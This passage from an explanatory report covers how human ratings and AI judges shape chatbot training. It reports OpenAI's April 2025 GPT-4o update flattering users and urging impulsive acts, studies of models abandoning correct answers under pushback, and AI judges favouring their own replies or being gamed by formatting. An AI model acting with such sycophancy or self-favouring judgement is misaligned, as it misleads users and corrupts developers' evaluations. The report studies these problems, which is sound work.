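A similar problem reached the public on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day, which took about a day.

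OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably made the problem worse.

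Before the release, OpenAI's standard behaviour tests found nothing wrong, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

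According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, but these were hardly independent of one another. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of judgement the update had added to training, so testing with more users would probably not have revealed a shared preference for answers that agreed with them.

Thumbs-up ratings may also be a particularly risky source of reward because they come from the people who wrote the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than those of independent raters. A user who holds a false belief will tend to prefer a reply that agrees with it, while an independent rater might not. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the update's other changes. OpenAI's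 account is therefore an informed guess about the cause, though it is good evidence about the decision to launch the update.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good.

### How much of this comes from raters?

More recent work suggests that ratings are only one source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, at successive stages of training. They used multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly without help.

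Even models that had only been pre-trained shifted their answers towards a wrong guess in the prompt. They shifted further when the guess came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who is usually wrong. These models had not been trained on raters' judgments, so they must have learned this deference from ordinary text.

When the model had already answered and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," pre-trained models mostly kept their answers. Every later version changed correct answers more often, and the released models did so more than half the time on the questions where their confidence had been lowest. Naming an alternative had an even stronger effect. "I think the answer is X" changed 12–52% of the trained models' correct answers when it came with the question, and 61–100% when it came as a follow-up.

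This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and before any training on preference comparisons. Preference training then made it worse in the OLMo 2 family of models and reduced it in the Tülu 3 family. Developers get the example replies from human writers or existing chatbots, so the replies may themselves reflect someone's taste for deference, but Yao and colleagues could not identify the specific cause. The main tests used small models that answered with a single letter, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026, which reason at length before they answer. Even with perfectly unbiased preference ratings, though, a developer would probably still have some sycophancy to remove.

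Results are hard to compare across studies because researchers don't agree on what sycophancy is. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main ways of measuring it and notes that the research did not check how people perceive the replies. A reply that one test counts as flattery might seem merely polite to the person who receives it.

### When disagreement isn't error

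For some questions, a reply has no true quality that raters can get right or wrong, although everything so far assumes it does. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to quote a line containing a slur from a popular song. One reply quotes the line in full, and the other masks the slur. Of 100 raters, 60 prefer the full quotation and 40 the masked one. Twenty of the raters belong to the group the slur insults, and 16 of those prefer the masked one.

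How the developer should use these votes depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of a population. Each calls for different hiring, instructions and ways of combining the votes. Evidence has two rows in the table because it can concern either a fact or what a community thinks.

| Role | Whom to hire | What to ask | What to do with the 60–40 split |
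|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People whose answers match the designers' on test cases | Which reply best fits company policy? | Treat it as noise and take the majority, or overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know about the harm slurs do, including some whom this one targets | Given what you know, would the full quotation do harm? | Look for the right answer, usually by majority |
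| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Would most people find the full quotation offensive? | Keep the percentages, perhaps by group |
| Authority | A random, representative panel | Should the chatbot be allowed to quote the slur? | Apply a fair voting rule and accept the result |

A simple majority of raters favours the full quotation, but support is only 20% among the people whom the slur insults, compared with 70% among the other raters. This split is the main finding for anyone measuring the community's views, though a designer who wants raters to extend company policy can ignore it. A panel with authority might follow the overall majority, or its rules might require a majority in both groups, which would keep the slur masked. Coyne treats majority rule as a starting point and says the choice needs further moral argument.

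Even when the data accurately record how raters split, training can almost eliminate the minority's view from the chatbot's answers. A 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, a chatbot that starts out undecided and trains at β = 10 will then quote the slur in full 98% of the time.

Coyne thinks developers often mix these roles without noticing. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgement, which was OpenAI's stated aim. But some of the instructions asked only for outputs that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", so raters had to guess whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Some of their disagreement may come from applying different standards. It is worse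 when a company removes raters who disagree with it and then credits its decisions to independent raters, because it appears to share responsibility that it has kept.

Coyne proposes collecting different kinds of judgement separately. Designers can reasonably dictate a chatbot's tone, since it is their product. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence from experts. He favours a representative panel for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. This is his least convincing example, because the question has a factual answer and a panel could vote to withhold it. The approach also costs more, and someone still has to decide how much each kind of judgement counts when they conflict. But it would at least stop a company from treating a medical error and a difference in taste as the same kind of disagreement.

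### Whose votes, and how many?

The make-up of the rater pool affects the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review several studies of this effect. Sap and colleagues found that raters' identities and beliefs influence which comments they label as toxic. Santy and colleagues found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with the judgments of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Davani and colleagues showed that on subjective tasks, a model that keeps each rater's perspective separate can outperform one trained on majority votes. Much of this work covers labels for existing text, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are when people compare chatbot replies.

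"Jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues that Coyne discusses, requires a developer to choose openly whose views count. The system models each rater individually, and the developer specifies which groups should decide a case and in what proportions. When Gordon and colleagues properly counted the labels of minority groups, their toxicity classifier's measured performance fell. They argued that the lower figure was more accurate, since no classifier can satisfy everyone when people disagree.

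The number of raters an item needs also depends on the kind of question. A handful may be enough if the question has a right answer. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their disagreements were all independent mistakes, each contractor was right about 84% of the time, and a majority vote would be right 93% of the time with three contractors and 97% with five.

When a shared bias makes raters more likely to be wrong than right, adding votes makes the result worse. If a misconception is so persuasive that each rater has only a 45% chance of choosing the truth, a majority vote of five raters is right 41% of the time, and a vote of 101 only 16%. The developer would do better to pay one person to look up the answer.

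Measuring a divided opinion takes far more people. If the public splits 60–40, the majority of five randomly chosen raters will contradict the public's majority about 32% of the time, compared with 2% for a panel of 101. Even the larger panel would include only about ten people from a group that makes up a tenth of the population. If that group is evenly split, the estimated share of its members who hold either view has a standard error of 16 percentage points. To reduce that to 5 points, the developer would have to recruit about 100 members of the group.

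## How can raters be checked when there is no answer key?

Most rating tasks have no known right answer, so managers check raters by relying on assumptions, such as that an expert reviewer is right or that different raters make unrelated mistakes. The methods below are ordered from those that need some known answers to those that need none. Nearly all of them are better at catching careless raters than at catching an error that all the raters share.

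### Gold items and second review

Some managers hide tasks with known answers, called gold items, in ordinary work, then count each rater's mistakes on them and tie pay or future work to the result. This reliably detects guessing if there are enough gold items. Suppose a careful rater gets 98% of them right, while a careless one guesses on a fifth of all tasks and gets about 88%. With 10 gold items and one mistake allowed, 98% of careful raters pass, but so do 67% of careless ones. With 50 items and three mistakes allowed, 98% of careful raters still pass, but only 15% of careless ones do.

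Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold items, because raters can game a smaller set. The items should also look like ordinary work. In an experiment with 90 paid raters, some gold items were normal comparisons with a clear winner, and others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Mistakes on the normal comparisons better predicted how accurate raters were on the rest of their work.

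To find clear comparisons, the team picked those on which a reward model was most confident. In most of six public datasets, the model matched the human choice more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. The team suggests that experts then filter the selection. Skipping that step would be a mistake because reward models learn from earlier raters, so errors those raters shared can end up in the answer key.

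Gold items are also mostly easy because they need certain answers, and better selection can't remove this weakness. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers, for example, spotted planted mismatches but missed errors in confident replies. In *Testing the Tester*, an article for the testing company Testlio, Bedassee (2026) argues that the most useful test cases lie near a scoring boundary, such as the one between "fully correct" and "partially correct". The answer key is also most likely to be wrong in these cases, so Bedassee advises checking it when several good raters disagree with it.

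In a second review, an expert re-rates a sample of a rater's ordinary work and compares the results. This covers difficult tasks, but it treats the expert's answer as the standard, which works badly on close calls. If 70% of careful people would choose reply A in each comparison, a careful rater and a careful expert will agree on only 58% of the comparisons (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A rater who flips a coin on a fifth of the tasks will agree with the expert on 56%, and it takes thousands of reviews to distinguish that rater from a careful one.

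Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *How Humans Help LLMs* that even an ideal test, which uses the true split of opinion on every comparison, would need roughly 100 to 500 expert reviews per rater on three of four preference datasets. If a rater makes 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check would mean experts redoing roughly 10% to 50% of them. A firm that could afford this could hire the experts as raters instead, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

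Their cheaper alternative is to give raters some comparisons twice. If careful raters change their minds 5% of the time, they repeat 95% of their choices, while a rater who chooses at random on a fifth of the tasks repeats 86%. That gap is much easier to detect than the one between 58% and 56%, though careful raters probably change their minds more often when the replies are close in quality. The method also can't detect a consistent bad habit, such as always choosing the longer reply.

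### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Managers can also compare raters with one another, which requires neither an expert nor an answer key. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two raters agree, but this can be misleadingly high when nearly every item belongs in one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose raters A and B each label 100 replies as safe or unsafe:

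| | B says safe | B says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| A says unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 replies, so raw agreement is 0.90. Each calls 90% of replies safe. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieved:

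kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.1 to 0.8. Kappa is low partly because each rater called few replies unsafe. Both flagged only five of the 15 replies that at least one of them flagged, which is a poor result if the purpose is to find unsafe replies.

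Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, not how accurate they are. If two raters are each right 90% of the time, make independent mistakes, and judge replies of which half are unsafe, their kappa is 0.64. If only 5% of the replies are unsafe, it falls to 0.25, although the raters are just as accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter conclude in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels.

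Agreement between raters is not enough, because they can agree on a mistake. If 15 of the 85 replies that A and B both called safe contained dangerous advice that neither recognised, kappa would still be 0.44. Two raters who always gave the wrong answer would score a perfect 1. Difficult items make this worse, because people tend to miss the same things. In one project that Carpenter or Passonneau worked on, raters looking for names in text overlooked the same hard-to-spot ones, which raised their agreement.

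Raters can also give the same score for different reasons. In an example from Bedassee, two testers mark a reply "partially correct", one because it omits an eligibility requirement and the other because its tone is too informal. Asking raters for written reasons would reveal this, whereas pressing them to agree more would hide it and suppress legitimate disagreement on some questions.

### Estimating error rates without the answers

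Agreement statistics don't show which of two raters is better. With three or more, it is often possible to work this out. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. It estimates the true labels and each person's error rates together:

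1. Give every item a provisional label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as true and calculate how often each rater departs from them.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose raters A, B and C each label the same 100 replies as safe or unsafe. For simplicity, assume that safe and unsafe replies are equally common and that each rater is equally accurate on both. All three agree on 70 replies. C disagrees with the other two on 20, A does on 5, and B does on 5. Measured against the majority label, A and B are each 95% accurate and C is 80%.

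When A disagrees with B and C about a reply, either A is wrong and the others are right (0.05 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.038), or A is right and the others are wrong (0.95 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0095). The odds are 4 to 1 in favour of B and C, so the method counts the reply as four-fifths of a mistake by A and one-fifth of a mistake by each of the others. After one round, C's estimated accuracy drops to about 78%. Further rounds leave A and B at 94.7% and C at 78.0%.

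These estimates are based entirely on how often the raters agree. A and B agree on 90 replies, but each agrees with C on only 75. If their mistakes are independent, C must be the least accurate.

The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true category, which can overturn a majority vote. In an example adapted from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of replies are unsafe, and the raters have these records:

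| Rater | Unsafe replies marked unsafe | Safe replies marked unsafe | Vote on this reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Unsafe |
| B | 65% | 30% | Unsafe |
| C | 90% | 20% | Safe |

If the reply is unsafe, the probability of these votes, weighted by how common unsafe replies are, is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. If it is safe, the same calculation gives 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The chance that the reply is unsafe is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. A and B raise so many false alarms that their two votes together count for less than C's single vote.

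Passonneau and Carpenter also used the method on real data, in which up to 25 crowd workers chose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. The method gave confident labels for most sentences, even for words on which trained raters had agreed poorly, and the data cost less than half as much as data collected the conventional way.

The method's weak point is its assumption that raters make mistakes independently. In the example with 100 replies, suppose A and B both ask the same chatbot, and it is wrong on the 20 replies where C disagrees. C is now the best rater, but the method gives the same estimates as before and ranks C last. It can also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but may not be the best overall, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) notes, so the result can depend on the starting labels. If most raters are systematically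 wrong, the method can't separate truth from error.

A few trusted labels help with both problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene model to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, starting from 400 human gold labels. The gold labels were essential because there were only two raters, and their rate of agreement alone can't show which rater is more accurate. Researchers can also use trusted labels to correct an AI judge's scores.

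### Paying for honest reports

Statistical methods find bad ratings after people have made them. Some economists and computer scientists have instead tried to design payments so that raters earn the most by working honestly, even when nobody can verify their ratings.

Paying raters to agree with each other doesn't ensure honest ratings. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example that applies easily to chatbot replies. Half of all replies are good and half are bad, and a rater gets a favourable impression of 85% of the good ones and 45% of the bad ones. A rater with an unfavourable impression of a reply should still expect a 54% chance that the next rater will have a favourable one. If raters are paid for agreement, that rater should lie and call the reply good.

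*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows how raters' standards can fall over time. Suppose raters pass every reply above some standard, and most replies pass. A rater then does better by passing a borderline reply, because the others probably will too. Once everyone does this, the standard falls and the same reasoning applies to replies just below the new standard, until the raters pass everything.

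Miller and colleagues' solution, peer prediction, treats each report as a forecast of another rater's report. A rater says only "good" or "bad", and the firm calculates how likely the other rater is to say "good", which is 71% after a "good" report and 54% after a "bad" one. The rater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability this forecast assigned to the other rater's actual report.

The rater with the unfavourable impression has an expected score of −0.69 for honestly reporting "bad" and −0.75 for dishonestly reporting "good", because the forecast based on "good" is overconfident. Honesty is therefore the better choice, as long as the other rater is honest too. The firm can add a constant to make the payments positive, and multiply the scores to make effort worthwhile.

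The multiplier has to be large because, in this example, a rater who reads the reply scores on average only 0.024 points more than one who always says "good" without reading. If reading takes a dollar's worth of effort, each point must be worth about $41 to make up for it.

That creates a serious problem, because raters can earn more by all saying "good". Each then scores the logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 for honest raters. At $41 a point, they earn about $12 more per reply without reading anything. A rater who says "bad" while the others say "good" scores −0.62, so nobody has a reason to switch. Game theorists call this an uninformative equilibrium. Each person is making the best choice given what the others do, but the reports contain no information about the replies.

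Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, and calling in an expert when the pattern of reports looks suspicious. The firm can also subtract another rater's score from each payment so that the group can't earn more in total by colluding, though colluding raters would still avoid the effort of reading.

Later work has closed some of these gaps. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) modifies the payments for yes-or-no reports so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium, including the uninformative ones. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016), by the same researchers, shows that in a large class of schemes, honesty can't pay strictly more than an agreement to swap the labels, in which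 everyone says "good" for bad and "bad" for good. Raters are unlikely to coordinate on that by accident, and a few items with known answers would expose it.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each rater for an answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score is

ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)

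A rater therefore gains by giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of raters call a reply misleading. Those raters predict that 30% will call it misleading, while the rest predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 18%, so "misleading" scores ln(0.30/0.18), or about 0.49, and "fine" scores −0.14. This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so they expect that opinion to be more common than the average person predicts. A smaller part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

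Unlike Miller and colleagues' scheme, the truth serum doesn't require the firm to know in advance how often good and bad replies occur. But it needs many raters per reply, and it also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone says "fine" and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero. Honest raters also average zero when the two parts of the score have equal weight, so raters lose no points on average by all being lazy. Giving the predictions half as much weight would put honest raters ahead, but in this example by only 0.025 points on average.

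A firm that has some trusted answers should probably use them instead of these schemes. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared a large set of peer-prediction schemes with a simple alternative: occasionally check a rater against a trusted evaluator, and otherwise pay a fixed amount. The simple scheme gave stronger incentives with fewer checks. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed the schemes proposed since the truth serum, likewise suggests that simple ones may be easier to test and apply. Raters also have to believe that honest answers will earn them more, and few will work through the scoring formula to check.

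### Can working conditions shift everyone's ratings?

None of these methods would easily detect a change that affected most raters at once. In a paper first released in July 2026, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful work can cause such a change. They use the term "rater state shift" for a lasting change in raters' mood, attention or self-control. The shift becomes a confound when it alters the choices raters record, and a correlated bias when raters under the same conditions shift together.

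Specifically, they predict that raters under sustained strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and are slower to suggest practical help. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or carry over from other work, such as labelling violent material.

They calculate that if strain affects 20% of ratings and makes the comforting reply 15 percentage points more likely to win, an even split becomes 53 to 47, a reward gap of 0.12. Under the formula from the previous section, with β at 10, a chatbot that started out giving the comforting reply half the time would end up giving it 77% of the time. The 20% and the 15 points are illustrations, and nobody has measured either.

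The paper makes five predictions:

- Raters' preference for validating replies grows with their exposure to distressing content.
- Models show the comforting style mostly on prompts about distress or loneliness, and hardly at all on neutral ones.
- Models trained by raters in different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models offer much more validation than redirection towards practical help.
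- On prompts at the border between emotional support and a safety refusal, affected models refuse less often.

Outsiders can't test the prediction about exposure, because it requires private data on individual raters. To test the other predictions, the proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Auditors collect at least five replies to each prompt from every model and measure features such as the density of validating phrases and how early the first one appears. A planned pilot would compare three training stages of one small open model, Tülu 3 8B, and drop any feature that the software can't measure reliably.

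So far this is an argument and a research plan, with no new data from raters or models. The evidence on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who compare chatbot replies. Even a successful pilot would show only that the software can measure a comforting style. Companies may make their chatbots warm on purpose, so a model's warmth is weak evidence of its raters' mood.

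Looking for drift in the ratings themselves would be a much more direct test. If strain matters, a rater's choices should change during a shift or after a run of distressing prompts, and raters in the same conditions should change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say the hypothesis would be weaker if no such drift remained after accounting for topic, model version and changes to the rules. A company could also assign prompts in random order, so that a harder batch at the end of the day couldn't explain the result. This would require little more than the company's existing task software.

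### What an outside auditor would need

Most of these checks need records that a company can easily keep but that a finished dataset often leaves out.

| Record | What it lets an auditor check |
|---|---|
| Every individual vote, before averaging | Agreement, Dawid–Skene estimates and minority views |
| A code for each rater, in place of a name | Each person's error rates, consistency and drift |
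| Timestamps | Rushed work, and changes during a shift |
| Guidelines, with the date of each change | Whether a rater made a mistake or followed an older rule |
| Gold items and their results | Carelessness, and whether the answer key itself is sound |
| Task assignments and earlier content seen | Whether distressing work affects later ratings |

An auditor would also need to know how the company chose the items that more than one person rated. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a common practice: two or more raters label a sample until they agree well enough, and then one person labels each remaining item. Few teams ask whether the sample resembles the rest. If the sample was easier to label, its kappa will overstate how well raters would agree on the whole dataset.

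The preference datasets open to researchers usually contain the prompt, the replies and the rater's choice, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. Many include timestamps, and some identify raters by code, though not reliably. They usually omit workload, breaks and the content a rater saw earlier, and they often omit detailed logs of who received which task. Public sources rarely show how many people do both safety labelling and preference comparisons.

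Outsiders know less about the data behind commercial chatbots, because companies keep individual rating histories and working conditions private. OpenAI reported how many contractors worked on InstructGPT and how often they agreed, which is useful but not enough to re-estimate any contractor's error rate. Project Lily's rules, known only from a leak, reportedly kept changing, so two reviewers could score the same reply differently in different weeks while both followed instructions. An auditor without dated guidelines would count that as a disagreement between raters.

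## How reliable are AI judges?

Outsiders without access to raters' records can still test an AI judge directly. They can swap the order of two replies, or change an answer's formatting, and see whether the judge's verdict changes. Researchers have run many such tests since 2023. AI judges have become far better at recognising correct answers, but they still make errors that a simple agreement score doesn't show.

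### Why AI judges spread

Human ratings are slow and expensive. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two AI judges score 2,000 replies, and estimated that human annotators would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) says developers turned to AI partly because people can't keep up with a training run that constantly needs new scores.

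Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known evidence on the reliability of AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected six chatbots' answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

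GPT-4 and the human participants agreed only about 70% of the time when two chatbots were closely matched, and nearly 100% of the time when one was much better. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model is usually comparing closely matched ones. When participants disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its verdict, which they found reasonable in 75% of cases. They were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things they had missed, but a confident explanation can also sway people when it is wrong.

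Agreement with people has barely risen since. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, again without ties, the judges agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, so the best only matched GPT-4's result from 2023. (An 85% score corresponded to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, apparently because the kappa calculation included ties.) The human verdicts probably limit the scores, since no judge can consistently match people who often disagree with one another.

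Judges differ much more on questions with a right answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether a judge can pick the correct answer from a pair, and at the time a judge based on GPT-4o did so about 57% of the time, little better than chance. When Norman and colleagues ran the test, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 96%. Some of that improvement comes from a different procedure, because GPT-4o also scored higher in their test, at 67%. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer who picks a judge for its agreement with people may get one that is bad at recognising correct answers.

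### Position, length and formatting

To measure position bias, researchers show a judge each pair of answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues made the test hard by pairing answers from the same chatbot, which were often about equally good. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and otherwise mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent only 24% of the time.

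Newer judges vary a lot in how much the position of an answer affects their choice. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost exactly half the time, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, favoured one position by 69% to 31%. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, still favoured one by 58% to 42%. The direction varies too. On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer in all five languages tested. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the answers affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 comparisons, and in 794 of those it chose whichever answer came second in both orders.

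Running the same test again doesn't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the two most position-biased judges that Norman and colleagues tested, yet both had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the cost.

Padding also fooled some early judges. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 9% of the time. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict, but ordinary answers differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation can miss a preference for padding. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik tested for that preference more directly by lengthening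 answers to about 2.8 times their original size. He also presented the same content as plain prose and in markdown, the formatting code for headings, bullet points and bold type.

Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other answer. An unbiased judge would score 0.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for the formatted answer |
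|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Formatting may make answers easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The samples are small, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is large enough to take seriously. A developer could probably raise its score with several of these judges just by adding bullet points.

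In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) list 12 biases and test for most of them by changing something irrelevant. They might add an invented book reference to the worse answer or tell the judge that 90% of people prefer it. Anyone who knows of such a weakness can use it to game the judge.

Better instructions help AI judges agree with people. Soumik asked judges to score each answer against five criteria and reason step by step, and showed them the answers in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71%, the highest in the study.

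### Judges that approve too much

Many AI judges also accept most of what they are given, including work that is wrong. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study led from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students and then judge all of that feedback. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback, which gave wrong advice or described code that wasn't there.

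Overall accuracy hides the judge's failure to catch most invalid feedback, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, which is less than the 92.5% a program would score by approving everything.

Taking a majority vote among the 14 judges didn't solve the problem. The vote caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, presumably because the judges tended to miss the same errors. Rejecting an item whenever at least four judges objected raised this to 31%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

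This is one task, and the models date from 2023 to 2025. The newest judges probably do better, given their results on JudgeBench. But JudgeBench shows the judge a correct answer beside the wrong one, and a wrong answer is harder to spot on its own.

### Do judges favour their own replies?

Early studies suggested that AI judges favour their own answers. Zheng and colleagues found that, compared with human voters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 showed no such effect, and the researchers thought their data too limited to settle the matter. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference in news summaries to models' ability to recognise their own text. *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports self-preference of up to 73 percentage points in 8,000 blind comparisons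 of dictionary definitions.

A judge that often votes for its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On maths questions that only one of the two models had got right, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself were for a correct answer.

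However, when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in maths and 73% on factual questions. Both results can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Suppose only the judge is right on 90 questions and only its opponent is right on another 10. If the judge votes for itself on all 90 and on 86% of the 10, about 91% of its votes for itself are correct, but it rarely catches its own mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length before the verdict.

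Most questions that need a judge have no checkable answer. For these, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, a study from Amazon, used human scores as the measure of quality. Simplified, their model is

judge's score = judge's general leniency + β × human score + γ (if the reply is its own) + λ (if the reply is from a related model)

Here β is how closely the judge follows the human scores, and γ is its self-preference. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the judge has no general leniency, then for two replies that people scored at 0.5, it would give 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to one from an unrelated model.

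The researchers fitted this statistical model to 5,364 replies from nine AI models, each reply scored by three trained people on six qualities. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own replies and those of related models. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own replies. A judge may also favour models trained on its output, which researchers call preference leakage. The method relies heavily on the human scores, so if a judge rates its own reply higher for a real strength that people missed, the method counts that as bias.

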